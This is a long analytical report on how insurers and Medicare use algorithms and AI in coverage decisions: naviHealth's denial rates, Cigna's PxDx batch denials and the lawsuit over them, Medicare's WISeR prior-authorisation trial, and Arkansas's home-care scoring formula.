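UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth processed half of the nursing requests in the June 2024 data, for UnitedHealth and other insurers. It denied 14% of them, compared with 11% for insurers' own reviewers and 9% for other contractors. It also handled more than a third of the requests for long-term acute care and rehabilitation hospitals, and denied 73% of the long-term acute care requests and 68% of the rehabilitation requests. Both rates were higher than those of insurers' own reviewers and other contractors, according to Becker's.

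These comparisons don't show that naviHealth treated the same patients more harshly, because insurers that hire it may have sicker members, receive weaker requests or want stricter reviews. A fairer test would compare requests that the same hospitals sent to the same insurer, some reviewed by naviHealth and some by the insurer's own staff.

Insurers and their contractors denied 40% of nursing home residents' requests for skilled nursing care, compared with 11% of other patients' requests. naviHealth's denial rate for residents was nearly 50% higher than other insurers', according to the senators' letter.

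LeadingAge reports two explanations from insurers. Some said that residents could return to their nursing homes and have occasional skilled care or outpatient therapy there. That may be reasonable for some patients, though LeadingAge notes that it also probably costs the plan less. Others said that some residents were too impaired to take part meaningfully in daily therapy. This is a weak reason for a general refusal, because a patient can qualify through a daily need for skilled nursing alone.

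Insurers reversed 97% of the naviHealth nursing denials that patients appealed. Insurers decide these appeals themselves, so the figure depends partly on how readily they grant them, though LeadingAge treats it as the error rate of the contractor's algorithm or AI tools. UnitedHealth, which presumably accounts for much of naviHealth's work, reversed the denial in almost every appeal it received.

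It is also doubtful that naviHealth's algorithm played any part in these denials. UnitedHealth says coordinators stopped using nH Predict for prior authorisation in May 2023, 13 months before the requests that HHS OIG studied. If so, the tool cannot explain the 14% denial rate. The company gave this account while defending a lawsuit, and HHS OIG's findings neither confirm nor contradict it. The hospital figures are consistent with it, since naviHealth also denied a larger share of requests than other reviewers did for care in the two kinds of hospital, where it says it does not use the tool.

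The audits cover only requests for admission, so they leave out the decisions for which naviHealth does use the tool. LeadingAge says that nursing facilities must send two to four more requests per stay to extend coverage. In their letter, the senators asked UnitedHealth how many notices ending coverage it had issued since 2023, how long patients had stayed before receiving one, and how often patients who won an appeal then received another notice.

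### How an audit could isolate the effect of software

HHS OIG plans to review a sample of post-acute case files in depth, according to LeadingAge. The audit could show how many denials were wrong, but not how many of those were caused by software, because auditors would need to know what the insurers' reviewers would have decided without it.

An experiment would show most clearly whether the software affects denial rates. The insurer would randomly split incoming requests into two groups and use the software for only one. If the groups were large enough, any substantial difference in denial rates would be due to the software. With about 1,900 requests in each group, the experiment would have an 80% chance of detecting a gap as large as the one between the denial rates of naviHealth (14%) and insurers' own reviewers (11%). naviHealth handled several thousand hospital requests in June 2024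 alone, so it could reach that number quickly.

The insurer would have to separate the groups before the software could influence any case. If a program determines which files reach a physician, a comparison that only hid its output from the physician would not measure that effect. For continued stays, the insurer would have to separate the groups before the coordinator chose a review date.

As with UnitedHealth's approval model, a higher denial rate might only mean that reviewers made fewer wrong approvals. To check, independent physicians would need to re-read both approvals and denials from each group without knowing the software's prediction or the insurer's decision. At least two should read each file, because experts can disagree considerably.

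If insurers refused to run an experiment, auditors could study what happened when a company started or stopped using a tool. One example is naviHealth's change in May 2023. UnitedHealth's nursing denial rate was almost the same in June 2024 as in 2022, which suggests that the nH Predict reports had little effect on admission decisions. But UnitedHealth was also planning to send more requests to naviHealth at the end of 2022, and Medicare's stricter rules took effect in 2024, so other changes could have hidden an effect. Auditors could learn more from monthly denial rates before and after May 2023, with the two kinds of hospital as a comparison group.

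Medicare does not yet routinely collect data in enough detail for this. HHS OIG recommended that Medicare collect a record of every request, including the type of care and the contractor. Medicare neither accepted nor rejected the recommendation, which HHS OIG lists as open. KFF reports that Medicare began a pilot in 2026 to collect more detailed data and expects to require reporting from 2027, but that the data will not be available for several years. A record of the type of care and the contractor would not show whether software had suggested a decision or a review date, so auditors would also need the insurer's own logs of what the software produced and who saw it.

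## Cigna's doctors and the bulk denial of claims

Cigna's PxDx process is far simpler than nH Predict, and there is less doubt about what it does. Software compares the codes on a bill with a list, and Cigna's reviewing physicians sign denials for the bills that fail this check. In March 2023 ProPublica, working with the news outlet The Capitol Forum, used internal records to report how quickly the doctors signed. The dispute since then has mostly been about whether a doctor who signs a batch of denials has decided those claims.

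### How PxDx works

PXDX is short for "procedure-to-diagnosis". Cigna keeps a list of tests and treatments and the diagnoses it accepts as a reason for each. If the procedure and diagnosis codes on a bill match the list, Cigna pays. If not, the software sets the claim aside, and a medical director signs the denial electronically along with many others. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," a former Cigna doctor told ProPublica. Cigna then tells the patient that the care was not medically necessary.

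PxDx is a fixed rule that makes no predictions and involves no machine learning, so a given pair of codes gets the same answer until someone at Cigna edits the list. Cigna applies the rule after the patient has had the care, and typically a few hundred dollars are at stake.

Alan Muney, a former paediatrician, led the team that built the system after Cigna hired him in 2010 to find savings. Former executives said that an ordinary denial, in which a nurse and then a doctor read the claim, could cost a few hundred dollars. Many of the tests cost no more than that, so Cigna had found it cheaper to pay for them. Muney said his group had built a similar system at UnitedHealthcare, which did not say directly whether it uses one.

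In 2014, Cigna added an autonomic nervous system test to its PxDx list. The test can detect nerve damage from diabetes, and Cigna had been paying every claim for it, whatever the patient's condition. Staff estimated that the change would lead to more than 17,800 denials a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per denial. They also expected "a negative customer experience". Reviewing each claim by hand would probably have cost more than $135, so the denials would save money only if reviewers spent little time on them. Some of the denials may still have been correct, since Cigna had previously paid for the test without regard to the patient's condition.

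### 300,000 denials in 100 hours

ProPublica reported that over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors used PxDx to deny more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That comes to about 100 hours, or two and a half working weeks for one doctor. If the doctors had spent five minutes on each claim, they would have needed about 25,000 hours, which is more than 70 doctors working full-time for two months.

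A few doctors signed a large share of the denials. According to an internal spreadsheet, the medical director Cheryl Dopke denied 121,000 claims in the first two months of 2022, and two colleagues denied more than 80,000 and 63,000. At the average speed, Dopke's denials would have taken about 40 hours.

The figures come from a column headed "PxDx", which counts denials, according to former Cigna doctors who spoke to the reporters. Cigna did not answer detailed questions about the column. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (Danas and Tishyevich, 2025), a court filing in which patients and Cigna each set out their case, the company calls the 1.2-second average inaccurate but gives no figure of its own. The exact number may not matter much, because even an average of 12 seconds would have given a doctor time to read two codes and perhaps glance at a policy, but not to read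 a patient's record.

The speed of the reviews does not show how many denials were wrong, and neither ProPublica nor Cigna has said how many of the rejected claims a doctor with the full file would have approved. The records do not give a denial rate either, because it is unclear how many claims PxDx approves. Appeals would reveal little, because Cigna expected only 5% of people to appeal a PxDx denial. On that estimate, about 285,000 of the 300,000 denials would never have been reviewed again.

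One patient who did appeal was Nick van Terheyden, a doctor with persistent bone pain. In the autumn of 2021 he had a $350 blood test, which confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. Cigna refused to pay, in a letter that Dopke signed. On appeal, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because van Terheyden's records showed no earlier deficiency, although he could hardly have documented one without a test. An independent reviewer ruled against Cigna seven months after the test. The second refusal suggests that automation was only part of the problem, since a doctor who consulted the records also wrongly refused the claim.

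### Cigna's account of the process

Cigna told ProPublica that it created the system to speed up payment for certain routine screenings, and that it was "incorrect" to say its doctors reject claims without examining them. Ron Howrigon, a former Cigna executive who now helps doctors in disputes with insurers, objected that Cigna had already been paying these claims. Each account could be true for different services, because a lookup can pay matching claims at once and reject the rest. But Cigna had been paying for the nerve test without review, so it is hard to see how the system could have sped up payment for a service like that.

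In its answer to the patients' lawsuit, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm". It admitted using the process to help pay for "high-volume, low-cost tests and treatments" and to determine whether certain services are medically necessary. PxDx follows fixed steps to match codes against a list, which makes it an algorithm in the ordinary sense of the word. Cigna would have a stronger argument if it meant that PxDx is not AI. The label matters little to the patients' main objection, which is that no doctor decided their claims, because a clerk with a paper list could have caused the same problem.

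Cigna's better argument, made in the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)*, is that its medical directors reviewed the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information on the claim, and approved the denial if they agreed. Cigna argues that they could do this quickly because the policies already reflect the scientific evidence. This argument has some merit, since a doctor doesn't need to read the whole record to reject a test that is useless for the patient's condition.

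Muney, who built the system, told ProPublica that PxDx claims are "not reviewed by a doc or nurse or anything like that". Cigna nevertheless cites the article in its defence, for the statement that PxDx simply identified claims it "had a right to deny". The reporters were paraphrasing Muney, so that statement is his opinion of his own system, not their own finding.

Cigna also says that PxDx never denies anyone care, because the patient has already received it. But a patient who gets an unexpected bill may hesitate to have the next test. Most of Cigna's contracts with in-network doctors bar the doctors from charging patients for what Cigna refuses to pay, so some patients should not receive a bill. In those cases, the doctor's practice bears the loss.

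### Kisting-Leung v. Cigna

Patients sued Cigna in federal court in California in July 2023, four months after the article. By the following summer the suit had six plaintiffs, all covered through employers' plans. Clarkson Law Firm's *Third Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) quotes the plan documents as promising that medical necessity is determined "by a Medical Director".

In its motion to dismiss, Cigna (2024) argued that the plans specify who decides but not how. Several plans state that procedures for determining necessity "vary" with the type of service. Judge Dale Drozd of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California rejected Cigna's argument in the *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). He wrote that Cigna's reading would let an algorithm make the decision "so long as a medical director pushes the button". He held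 that this reading conflicts with the plain language of the plans, even if the court gives Cigna the most generous latitude to interpret them.

Drozd had to assume at this stage that the patients' allegations about PxDx were true. His ruling therefore means that Cigna broke its promise if its doctors approved denials without reviewing the claims, but the patients still have to prove that they did.

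The patients made three legal claims. The first, for unpaid benefits, failed for all six because none had identified a plan term that covered the particular service. The second was that Cigna had breached its fiduciary duty under ERISA to run a plan according to its terms. The third relied on a California law that allows only a licensed health professional to deny care as medically unnecessary. ERISA overrides many state laws on employee plans but not those that regulate insurance, and Drozd found that this law regulates insurance.

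| Plaintiff | Care in dispute | Did Cigna use PxDx? | Claims that survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kisting-Leung | Two ultrasounds | No; Cigna said the plan did not cover the service | None |
| Thornhill | Genetic test of a mole | No; Cigna said it never received her records | None |
| Bredlow | Fertility treatment | No; Cigna said a code was missing or invalid | None |
| Dababneh | Vitamin D test | Yes, according to her denial letter | Fiduciary duty and California law |
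| Rentsch | Injections for neck pain | Yes, but Cigna admits it only for laboratory tests | Fiduciary duty |
| Abbas | Monitoring during back surgery, an epidural and a CT scan | Yes, for some services but not the scan | Fiduciary duty and California law |

The case is still named after Suzanne Kisting-Leung, but she dropped out because the court found that PxDx had played no part in her denials. A Cigna medical officer, Julie Kessel, swore that every PxDx denial produces its own letter and that Cigna had sent no such letter to Kisting-Leung, Thornhill or Bredlow. The patients' lawyers offered no evidence to the contrary and later decided not to amend the complaint. It is easy to mistake another denial for a PxDx one, since Kisting-Leung says she was told her ultrasounds were "not medically necessary", the same phrase that appears in PxDx denials. If half of the patients chosen for a lawsuit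 about PxDx had not been denied through it, the public is probably even worse at telling which denials come from software.

Randall Rentsch's lawyers argued that he learned of PxDx only from ProPublica in 2023, but they acknowledged that a denial letter in 2016 had mentioned it. Drozd ruled that Rentsch had waited too long to claim benefits or to sue under California law. His fiduciary claim survived because its deadline depends on what a patient actually knew, and the letter's mention of PxDx did not prove that he understood how Cigna was deciding his claims.

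Abdulhussein Abbas's case does not fit easily with Cigna's description of PxDx as a process for low-cost care. According to his complaint, the charges for monitoring during surgery were $36,565. Cigna admits that it used PxDx for "certain services" on the day of the operation, but does not say how much of that bill was for those services.

The surviving part of the case resembles the suit against UnitedHealth in that the patients could win without proving that anyone needed a test. That makes the case easier to prove but may limit what they can recover. Drozd confirmed that they can seek an order changing how Cigna handles claims. They also want Cigna to give up money it gained from PxDx, but he did not decide whether ERISA allows that.

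By August 2026 Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. The patients' lawyers were coordinating their questioning of its witnesses with a similar suit in Connecticut, Snyder v. Cigna. In the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (Morbey and Nicholson, 2026), the two sides proposed that the patients ask for class certification by 29 October 2026 and file their last brief on it in March 2027. The court had already set the trial for 30 November 2027. The filing lists only Dababneh and Rentsch as plaintiffs, so the California claim now appears to rest on a single vitamin D test.

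Cigna plans to argue that the denials differ too much for a class action. Each service has its own coverage policy, some patients appealed, and some never received a bill. The patients answer that Cigna put all the denied claims through the same process, and that they are challenging that process.

### What the signing doctors could know

A doctor's signature on a denial normally implies that the doctor has considered the case. According to Cigna's description, a doctor signing a PxDx denial could confirm that the coverage policy did not accept the diagnosis as a reason for the test, which the software had already established. The doctor could not see the patient's history or why the treating clinician had ordered the test, and would have had trouble noticing if a clinic had entered the wrong code. Two former Cigna doctors told ProPublica that the claims lacked even basic information such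 as race and gender.

These gaps matter most for diagnostic tests, because a treating clinician orders them before knowing what is wrong and may have only a symptom to put on the bill.

The signing doctors knew how little they had seen, and they knew how many denials they were signing because Cigna sent each of them a monthly scorecard. They were therefore in a different position from a reviewer misled by a persuasive AI summary. The process was designed so that doctors would hardly check at all, and this was more of a problem than automation bias.

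On the other hand, the doctors who signed may have had no say in the list. Cigna's legal department had also approved the process, according to a former executive who helped conceive it and who thought it might fall into "a legal gray zone". ProPublica does not report whether a doctor could take a claim out of a batch and ask for the records, or what happened to anyone who tried. That matters because a doctor who could have asked for records and never did bears much more of the blame than one who had to sign or quit.

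Medicare and Medicaid automatically stop payment on wrongly coded bills, but they do not use that system to reject care on medical grounds. Cigna told patients that their tests were medically unnecessary, a judgement its plans assigned to a doctor. If Cigna had written the list into the plans as exclusions, doctors might not have had to sign each refusal, but employers and patients could have seen in advance what the plans would not cover.

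The patients in Kisting-Leung sued two Cigna companies and 50 unnamed "Does", a legal placeholder for people or companies they might identify later, but did not name any of the doctors who signed the denials. ProPublica mentioned no disciplinary action against the three doctors whose denial totals it published, but its article came out before any licensing board could have responded to it. Some patients would not know which doctor to report. Samantha Dababneh's denial letter, from September 2023, was signed "Cigna Healthcare", with no doctor's name.

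Cigna's defence, like UnitedHealth's, could leave its doctors more exposed to liability than the patients' case does. If Cigna shows that its medical directors made the decisions, it will also have shown that one of them made 121,000 medical decisions in two months.

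## Medicare's own trial of AI prior authorisation

In January 2026 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency in charge of Medicare, began a trial called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model. Private technology companies use AI to help decide whether certain treatments for patients in traditional Medicare meet the programme's rules. The trial covers Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington and runs until the end of 2031. Outsiders can learn more about WISeR than about Cigna's or UnitedHealth's systems, because a federal agency has to answer requests for public records.

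### The treatments that need approval

WISeR covers 13 kinds of treatment. The most common is the epidural steroid injection for back pain. Others include fusion of bones in the neck, bone cement for spinal fractures, implanted nerve stimulators, and skin substitutes, which doctors apply to wounds that won't heal. According to CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions*, the agency chose these services because they already have public coverage criteria, can harm patients who don't need them, and may have a history of fraud or waste. CMS left out emergency care and anything too risky to delay. It also postponed adding two services, deep brain stimulation and an image-guided operation for spinal stenosis.

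According to KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare’s New WISeR Model* (2026), skin substitutes accounted for 83% of the $12.3 billion that traditional Medicare spent on these services nationwide in 2024. Their average price per service had risen from $2,300 in 2019 to $21,200. Prior authorisation cannot lower prices, and CMS addressed the price of skin substitutes separately in January 2026 by setting a national rate that it expects to cut spending on them by nearly 90%.

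KFF expected WISeR to have only a modest effect in its first year. About 207,500 people in the six states, or 3% of traditional Medicare's members there, used one of the services that now need approval in 2024. Nationwide, 86% of users had orthopaedic pain treatment and 9% had skin substitutes. Most of the patients who now need approval are therefore seeking treatment for pain, although the clearest evidence of waste concerns wound products such as skin substitutes.

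### From request to decision

A doctor in the six states can ask the WISeR contractor for approval before treating a patient, or treat the patient first and have the contractor review the bill before Medicare pays. CMS therefore describes prior authorisation as optional. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, called doctors' participation "largely involuntary" in *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026), because the same contractor judges the case either way. Previously, Medicare's regional claims processors reviewed only a small percentage of bills before payment.

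If the doctor asks for approval first, the contractor should answer within three days, or two if a delay could seriously endanger the patient. Its software compares the records with Medicare's criteria, and CMS wants it to approve requests automatically wherever possible. A clinician with relevant expertise must review every refusal, but the rule doesn't require that clinician to be a doctor.

Humata Health, the contractor in Oklahoma, says its system gives an "immediate yes" in 88% of cases where the clinical data support approval. If 800 of 1,000 requests qualified, the software would approve 704 at once, or about 70% of all requests. The other 96 would go to a human reviewer along with the 200 that didn't qualify. Almost a third of the requests that reached a reviewer would therefore qualify, so a reviewer who assumed that the software had already found a problem would often be wrong.

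### What the contractors earn

CMS pays the contractors a share of what Medicare saves when they refuse a request or a bill, and nothing for an approval. By contrast, Medicare pays its regional claims processors the cost of their reviews, whatever they decide. Medicare already pays some auditors a share of the overpayments they recover, but those auditors look only at bills that Medicare has paid, so the patient has already had the treatment.

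CMS's *WISeR Payment Methodology* explains how contractors' pay is calculated for bills reviewed before payment. The calculation starts with the amount Medicare would have paid, then applies a discount, a payment rate, and an adjustment for the contractor's accuracy and timeliness. Contractors can earn up to 20% of the savings, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group quoted in Fierce Healthcare's *Nonprofit Electronic Frontier Foundation sues CMS over AI prior authorization demonstration*. Citing records it later obtained, EFF reports that a low quality score reduces a contractor's pay by only 5% to 10%.

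This illustrative example uses the 20% and 10% figures, ignores the discount and assumes each treatment costs Medicare $1,000, so a refusal that stands earns the contractor $200. If 200 of 1,000 requests don't meet the criteria, the contractor earns $40,000 by refusing them.

| Wrongful refusals added | Number that stand | Pay before penalty | Pay after 10% penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | $40,000 | No penalty |
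| 20 | 18 | $43,600 | $39,240 |
| 50 | 45 | $49,000 | $44,100 |
| 50 | 25 | $45,000 | $40,500 |

A contractor that wrongly refuses 20 more patients loses money if the auditors catch it, but one that wrongly refuses 50 can still make money, because the penalty is a percentage of its pay and doesn't grow with each mistake. If the treating doctors get half of those 50 refusals reversed, as in the last row, the contractor gains only $500, which the cost of handling their requests would probably cancel out.

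CMS has other safeguards that the example leaves out. Doctors can resubmit a refused request as often as they like, and the contractor bears the cost of each review but can be paid only once per patient. It also loses its payment if the patient or doctor wins an appeal over the bill, and CMS can expel a contractor that makes too many errors. These rules make careless refusals less profitable, but they work best when doctors have the staff time to keep resubmitting, which many say they lack.

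WISeR's contractors don't necessarily have a stronger motive to refuse care than a Medicare Advantage insurer, which keeps everything it saves by refusing. But an unhappy Medicare Advantage member can switch plans, while a patient in Ohio can avoid the state's WISeR contractor only by leaving traditional Medicare or going to another state for treatment.

### Why patients can appeal only after treatment

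Unlike Medicare Advantage members, patients under WISeR can't appeal a refusal before having the treatment. Traditional Medicare's appeals system deals with decisions about payment, and when a contractor refuses a request there is no bill yet. The National Law Review explains that the first decision that can be appealed is the denial of the claim, which comes after the doctor has provided the service and billed Medicare.

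If a contractor refuses to approve an implanted nerve stimulator, the patient cannot appeal until she has had the operation and the claim has been denied. Her doctor can send the request again and ask to discuss it with a reviewer, but the same contractor decides. If she goes ahead with the operation, the doctor must first give her an Advance Beneficiary Notice, a form warning that Medicare will probably not pay, and she normally accepts responsibility for the bill. The regional claims processor then denies the claim, as WISeR's rules require after a refusal, and she or the doctor can appeal.

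The average payment for a stimulator service was about $17,200 in 2024, according to KFF. Until the appeal succeeds, either the patient has paid or the clinic is waiting for its money. If the doctor skipped prior authorisation and gave no warning, the clinic will often bear the loss. A refusal can also cost other clinicians their fees, because Medicare won't pay for related services once it has rejected the main one.

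Patients who can't take that risk go without treatment, and they have nothing to appeal. This weakens the rule that a contractor loses its payment after a successful appeal, since the contractor is least likely to lose payment for a wrongful refusal when the patient gives up.

### Fewer treatments in the first six months

Hannah Neprash of the University of Minnesota and Michael Barnett of Brown University published the first study of WISeR's effects in JAMA in October 2026. They used electronic health records to compare the six states with the rest of the country before and after the launch. The estimated effects below come from the University of Minnesota's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot test led to an immediate drop in use*, and the unadjusted changes come from Levin-Scherz (2026), *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care*.

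| Services | Change in the six states | Change elsewhere | Estimated effect of WISeR | January to March | April to June |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epidural steroid injections | −7% | +14% | −15% | −21% | −9% |
| Other WISeR services | −22% | −4% | About −20% | −21% | −18% |
| Services planned for WISeR but not included | −2% | +5% | Not significant | Not given | Not given |

The drop in use is probably real, but its size is less certain for injections than for the other services. Injections fell by only 7% in the six states, and most of the estimated effect comes from their growth elsewhere. That growth should count only if the six states would have had it too without WISeR. Services not subject to WISeR are a useful check because their use should not have changed. The change in their use differed between the six states and elsewhere by about seven percentage points, in the same direction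 as for the other services. That gap could be due to chance, especially if these were the two rare procedures that CMS postponed.

The effect on injections more than halved in the second quarter. Barnett, a physician, suggests that doctors may be adapting quickly. Some of the recovery may also come from delayed injections, since a patient who began an eight-week wait for approval in February would have had the injection in April. In that case, the lasting effect would be between those measured in the two quarters.

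*Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (2026), from the Brown University School of Public Health, quotes Neprash as saying that the study can't yet show "whether the care not received was wasteful or necessary". Levin-Scherz calls the services low-value, which is why CMS chose them. But some patients benefit from them, and the study didn't look at which patients went without.

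The savings are probably small by Medicare's standards. Traditional Medicare spent about $2 billion nationwide on these services in 2024, excluding skin substitutes, and the six states have about a fifth of its members. That suggests spending of roughly $400 million in those states. If that spending fell by 15% to 20%, Medicare would save $60 million to $80 million a year, before the cost of contractors and extra appeals.

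The study also doesn't show what AI contributed, because all six states got the software and the approval requirement at the same time. In the earlier study of Medicare drug plans, ordinary prior authorisation kept about 27% of patients from taking a drug. That figure isn't directly comparable, because drugs and injections differ, but an approval requirement can easily cause a fall of 15% or 20% without any AI.

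Results from Ohio might help to separate the effect of refusals from that of delay and paperwork. About a month before the launch, Innovaccer, the contractor for Ohio, told CMS that its software wasn't ready and that it would approve every request automatically until it was. If Innovaccer did so, and treatments fell as much in Ohio as in the other states, delay and paperwork would explain the fall better than refusals. Neprash and Barnett's published summaries don't give results by state.

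### Refusals and waiting times

CMS does not appear to have published totals for approvals, refusals, waiting times or reversals. Democrats in Congress asked it for more data in June 2026 (Olsen, 2026, *Democrats push for more data on Medicare AI prior authorization pilot*). The best figures so far come from EFF, which sued for CMS's records in March and released about 1,000 pages in September.

According to a status report from 30 March, two contractors had refused more than 20,000 requests between them in three months. One of them, Virtix Health in Washington state, had refused more requests than it approved, a denial rate more than twice that of traditional Medicare's older prior authorisation programmes.

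These are counts of requests, so a patient whose doctor resubmits three times may appear as three refusals. Some refusals will have been for missing documents. But 20,000 is still a large number for two contractors in a programme whose services reach about 207,500 people a year in all six states, so either refusals were common or many doctors had to resubmit repeatedly.

The same number works out to around 170 refusals per contractor per working day. At 15 minutes each, five or six full-time clinicians at each contractor could have handled them, so the total doesn't rule out proper review the way 1.2 seconds per claim did at Cigna. CMS would have to look at the contractors' logs to know whether reviewers spent 15 minutes on each refusal.

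The evidence of delay is stronger because some of it comes from CMS. *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear Care* (Hanson, 2026) describes letters that the agency sent to four of its six contractors between January and March.

| Contractor | CMS's complaint | Contractor's written reply |
|---|---|---|
| Genzeon, New Jersey | 459 cases awaiting a decision letter, some for 23 days | Took "full responsibility" and said it had resolved most of the causes |
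| Zyter, Arizona | No decision letters sent to doctors or patients | Blamed a late start and technical faults; said it was meeting deadlines by 28 February |
| Virtix Health, Washington | Blank or incomplete letters, and patterns of denials that raised questions | None released |
| Innovaccer, Ohio | Online portal still closed after an extended deadline | None released |

One request in the records that EFF obtained went unanswered for 83 days. In comments on a feedback form, doctors in Ohio described patients crying in pain while they waited. The comments illustrate how a missed deadline can affect someone with a spinal fracture, but they can't show how many patients suffered, because people with bad experiences are more likely to fill in such a form.

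Maria Cantwell, a Democratic senator who opposes WISeR, published figures from Washington's hospitals in April. Her office's *New Medicare Scheme Uses AI and New Prior Authorization Requirement* cites a state hospital association survey of 16 hospitals, in which procedures that used to take about two weeks had come to take four to eight. The University of Washington's hospitals waited an average of 15 to 20 days for an answer and had almost 100 patients waiting for epidural injections.

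The hospitals have an interest in less review, and it is unclear how they calculated the averages. The survey also describes the four to eight weeks as the wait for approval in one place and as the time to complete the procedure in another. The university's "before" figures of one day for urgent requests and three for standard ones are doubtful too, since traditional Medicare didn't require approval for most of these services before WISeR. But the long waits are consistent with CMS's own letters. One cause was that Virtix's portal let only the employee who had submitted a request see its progress, so the case could stall when that person was away.

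Michael Edgerly, a 78-year-old retired mailman in Cantwell's report, had severe back pain and needed an injection. Virtix refused it on 4 March and approved it on 30 March, more than seven weeks after the first request. He had offered to pay for it himself, but the clinic declined his offer while it contested the refusal. The injection let him walk again. He was presumably one of the patients whose treatment WISeR shouldn't have blocked, and he got it only because his doctor persisted.

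### Suspected errors by AI

Doctors have also blamed AI for mistakes in refusals. KFF Health News' *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays*, published in June 2026, reports two examples. An Arizona doctor requested an injection in a patient's neck and received a refusal about the mid-back. James Webb, a radiologist in Tulsa, noted four times in a patient's records that there was no numbness, but the contractor refused a spinal procedure, citing numbness.

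A language model or a tired person could make either mistake. Humata's chief executive, Jeremy Friese, said he had heard of no cases in which the AI made things up. The public can't check whether the AI was responsible, because CMS hasn't released enough about how the contractors' systems work. The examples are troubling either way, because WISeR's rules require a clinician to review each refusal, and anyone who compared these two with the records should have noticed the error. If the doctors' accounts are right, the clinician in each case either made the mistake or failed to catch it.

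Other complaints in the article have little to do with AI. Webb said that payments due within 15 days were taking six to eight weeks. Bill Curry, an Oklahoma cattle farmer, spent ten hours on the road for one injection because he learned of the new requirement only when he arrived for his first appointment. He was thinking of going to Kansas in future. If many patients crossed state lines like this, treatment counts would fall in the six states and rise elsewhere, and the JAMA study would overestimate the effect.

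CMS replies that WISeR doesn't change Medicare's coverage rules and only checks that doctors follow them. It says it audits the contractors' decisions, and it plans to exempt doctors whose requests nearly always meet the criteria. Abe Sutton, who heads the CMS centre running the trial, told KFF Health News that the aim is to reduce inappropriate care "without delaying appropriate care". He also acknowledged that only a small percentage of doctors and suppliers commit waste, fraud or abuse. Most of the paperwork therefore falls on people CMS doesn't suspect unless the planned exemption takes effect.

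GAO pointed out that a different reviewer, with new software and a financial stake in the result, might apply the unchanged written criteria differently.

### Repeal attempts and plans for expansion

GAO made that point in a legal decision in May 2026. Four Democratic senators had asked it whether CMS should have submitted the notice creating WISeR to Congress under the Congressional Review Act, a 1996 law that lets Congress cancel new federal rules through a fast-track procedure. The health department argued that the notice was only guidance and that its models are voluntary. GAO disagreed, mainly because the notice "effectively transfers decision-making authority" over claims from Medicare's claims processors to the WISeR contractors. The decision made a vote on repeal possible, but it didn't judge whether the programme works or order CMS to stop it.

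The Senate voted 46 to 50 in July against taking up the repeal resolution. The vote followed party lines, according to *Senate Republicans kill bid to end Medicare prior authorization pilot* (Olsen, 2026). But some Republicans also oppose WISeR. In June the Republican-led House Appropriations Committee approved a spending bill that would bar CMS from using federal money on WISeR or any similar programme in traditional Medicare. That bill stalled, and Congress passed a temporary spending law that left WISeR running.

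The temporary law expires on 11 December 2026, which gives opponents another chance to cut off the funding. Democrats take control of both chambers on 3 January and could then pass a repeal more easily, but the president could veto it.

CMS has said it may add companies, regions and services in later years. A June 2025 planning document that EFF obtained lists ideas including cancer treatment, MRI scans and air ambulances. Some of these would need much faster decisions than a back injection, and several contractors missed a three-day deadline even for the current treatments, which CMS chose partly because they could wait. Sutton said in June 2026 that CMS was not considering changes to the list of services for now.

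## Formulas that set hours of home care in Arkansas and Australia

In the cases so far, an insurer or contractor judged care that a doctor had already proposed or provided. In public programmes that pay for help at home, a scoring formula can set the weekly hours or yearly budget before anyone draws up a care plan. Someone who gets too little help then has to dispute the score, because no treatment was refused.

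### Arkansas replaces its nurses' judgement

For about 17 years, nurses for Arkansas's Medicaid programme decided how many hours of help with tasks such as dressing and bathing a disabled person would get each week, commonly allowing up to 56, according to the Arkansas Supreme Court (2017). Until 2013 the nurses asked about 30 questions. After that they used an assessment with more than 280, but still set the hours themselves, according to *ARChoices*, a presentation by Legal Aid of Arkansas, which later sued the state.

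In January 2016 Arkansas stopped letting nurses decide how many hours of home care each person received. Nurses still asked questions, such as whether a person needed help with eating or using the bathroom. But a method called Resource Utilization Groups (RUGs) now used the answers to sort each person into one of 23 groups, each with a fixed allotment of hours.

The change came when Arkansas merged two home-care programmes into one, called ARChoices. CMS, which also oversees Medicaid, approved the merger on the understanding that the state would adopt an objective tool for allocating hours, according to the Arkansas Department of Human Services' *Court Ordered Information*. A reasonable argument for such a tool is that two nurses might give the same person different numbers of hours, and neither could easily show that the other was wrong.

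One drawback of fixed groups is that a person near the edge of a group can lose many hours of care over one answer. Lecher (2018), in *What happens when an algorithm cuts your health care*, reported that some people lost dozens of hours a month because they scored a three instead of a four on one of a few items. The article describes Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, uses a wheelchair and needs help getting out of bed. A 2016 reassessment cut her hours by nearly half, although her needs had not changed.

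### The cuts and the coding errors

The plaintiffs said that RUGs had cut their hours by an average of 43%, which would take someone from 56 hours a week to about 32. The average cut across the whole programme was probably smaller, because people with large cuts are the most likely to sue. Legal Aid said that 4,000 people had their hours cut, which would be nearly half of the 8,800 people in ARChoices.

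Some of the cuts were mistakes. During the lawsuit, advocates discovered that the company installing the system had failed to account properly for diabetes and cerebral palsy, which lowered the hours of hundreds of people, according to The Markup (2020). A nurse could hardly have caught this error, because she could see that the result looked too low but not which answers the program had ignored. She also had no power to change the result.

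If Legal Aid's count is right, though, coding errors explain only a minority of the cuts. The formula presumably produced the rest as intended. Those cuts might have been too harsh, or the nurses might have been generous before, and comparing the old hours with the new ones doesn't show which.

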